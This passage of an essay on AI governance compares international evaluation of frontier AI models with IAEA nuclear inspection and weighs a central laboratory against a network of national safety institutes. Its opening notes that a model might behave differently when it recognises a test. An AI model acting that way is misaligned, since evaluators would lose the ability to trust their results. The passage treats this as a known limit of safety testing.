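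Unlike a uranium sample, a model might also behave differently if it recognised a test, which is one reason UK AISI and its partners recommended realistic tasks after the 2025 exercise. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore somewhat like finding no enriched particles on a swipe. It is some evidence of safety, but the model may still have the ability.

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities can also require dangerous knowledge. To judge whether a model gives correct advice on making a pathogen, an evaluator has to know the correct answer, and a list of such answers would be useful to a terrorist. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive data, such as questions about biological weapons (UK AISI).

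In assessing whether AI could help someone build nuclear weapons, the AI body would face the same problem the IAEA has long faced. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to find out whether its models could help someone build a bomb. A team with members from states without nuclear weapons could not legally repeat such a test, so the body would have to accept results from a nuclear-weapon state, ideally after experts from a rival nuclear-weapon state had checked them.

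### A central laboratory or a network

Supporters of a strong central laboratory argue that evaluators can keep up with AI only if they do research themselves. The 1946 American plan called for an international authority to study atomic explosives for the same reason. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would work this way, with researchers from many countries, large computers and early access to companies' models. Such a laboratory could develop new tests, settle disputes using its own evidence and offer good researchers interesting work, and no single government could close it by cutting a national budget.

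Ho and colleagues also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and that companies might not want to share their models with it. A laboratory that built its own frontier models, like the proposed CERN for AI, could also speed up the development it was supposed to make safe. Governments would then argue over who controlled its models. The Soviet Union and the United States couldn't agree on international ownership of the nuclear industry in the 1940s, even though the industry was still small.

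Those who prefer a network can point out that one already exists. The signatories of the Paris Call wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, and chose to build on the existing network. National institutes can employ people with security clearances and keep dangerous test data under national secrecy laws. A network is also harder to capture, because someone who wanted a false result would have to influence several institutes at once. It could start work sooner and at less cost.

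But the network's stability depends on that of its members. The American institute changed its name and priorities in 2025 after a change of government, and the British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name the same year. The members have since concentrated on the science of evaluation, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* notes. This work is valuable, but no member is required to test a particular model or publish the result. Most would also depend on a few companies' goodwill for access.

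The disagreement is partly about whether evaluators can stay competent without building frontier models. UK AISI's experience suggests that they can, at least for testing. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and it tested leading models before release without training any comparable model. However, it relied on companies for access. An international core team of that size would cost about a sixth of the IAEA's regular budget, which is much closer to the cost of Seibersdorf than to that of a CERN for AI. The team could write secret tests, repeat disputed ones and check the institutes, while the institutes did most of the routine testing and all work requiring national secrets.

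A team of this size could not do much original research, so it would keep relying on institutes and companies for new methods. If finding a model's dangerous abilities came to require the developer's own techniques, the case for a larger laboratory would be much stronger. Under an agreement that limited computing power, the body would mostly need inspectors and hardware engineers, and it could build that expertise over time, as the IAEA did with centrifuges. In either case, it would need access to models or data centres in both the United States and China.
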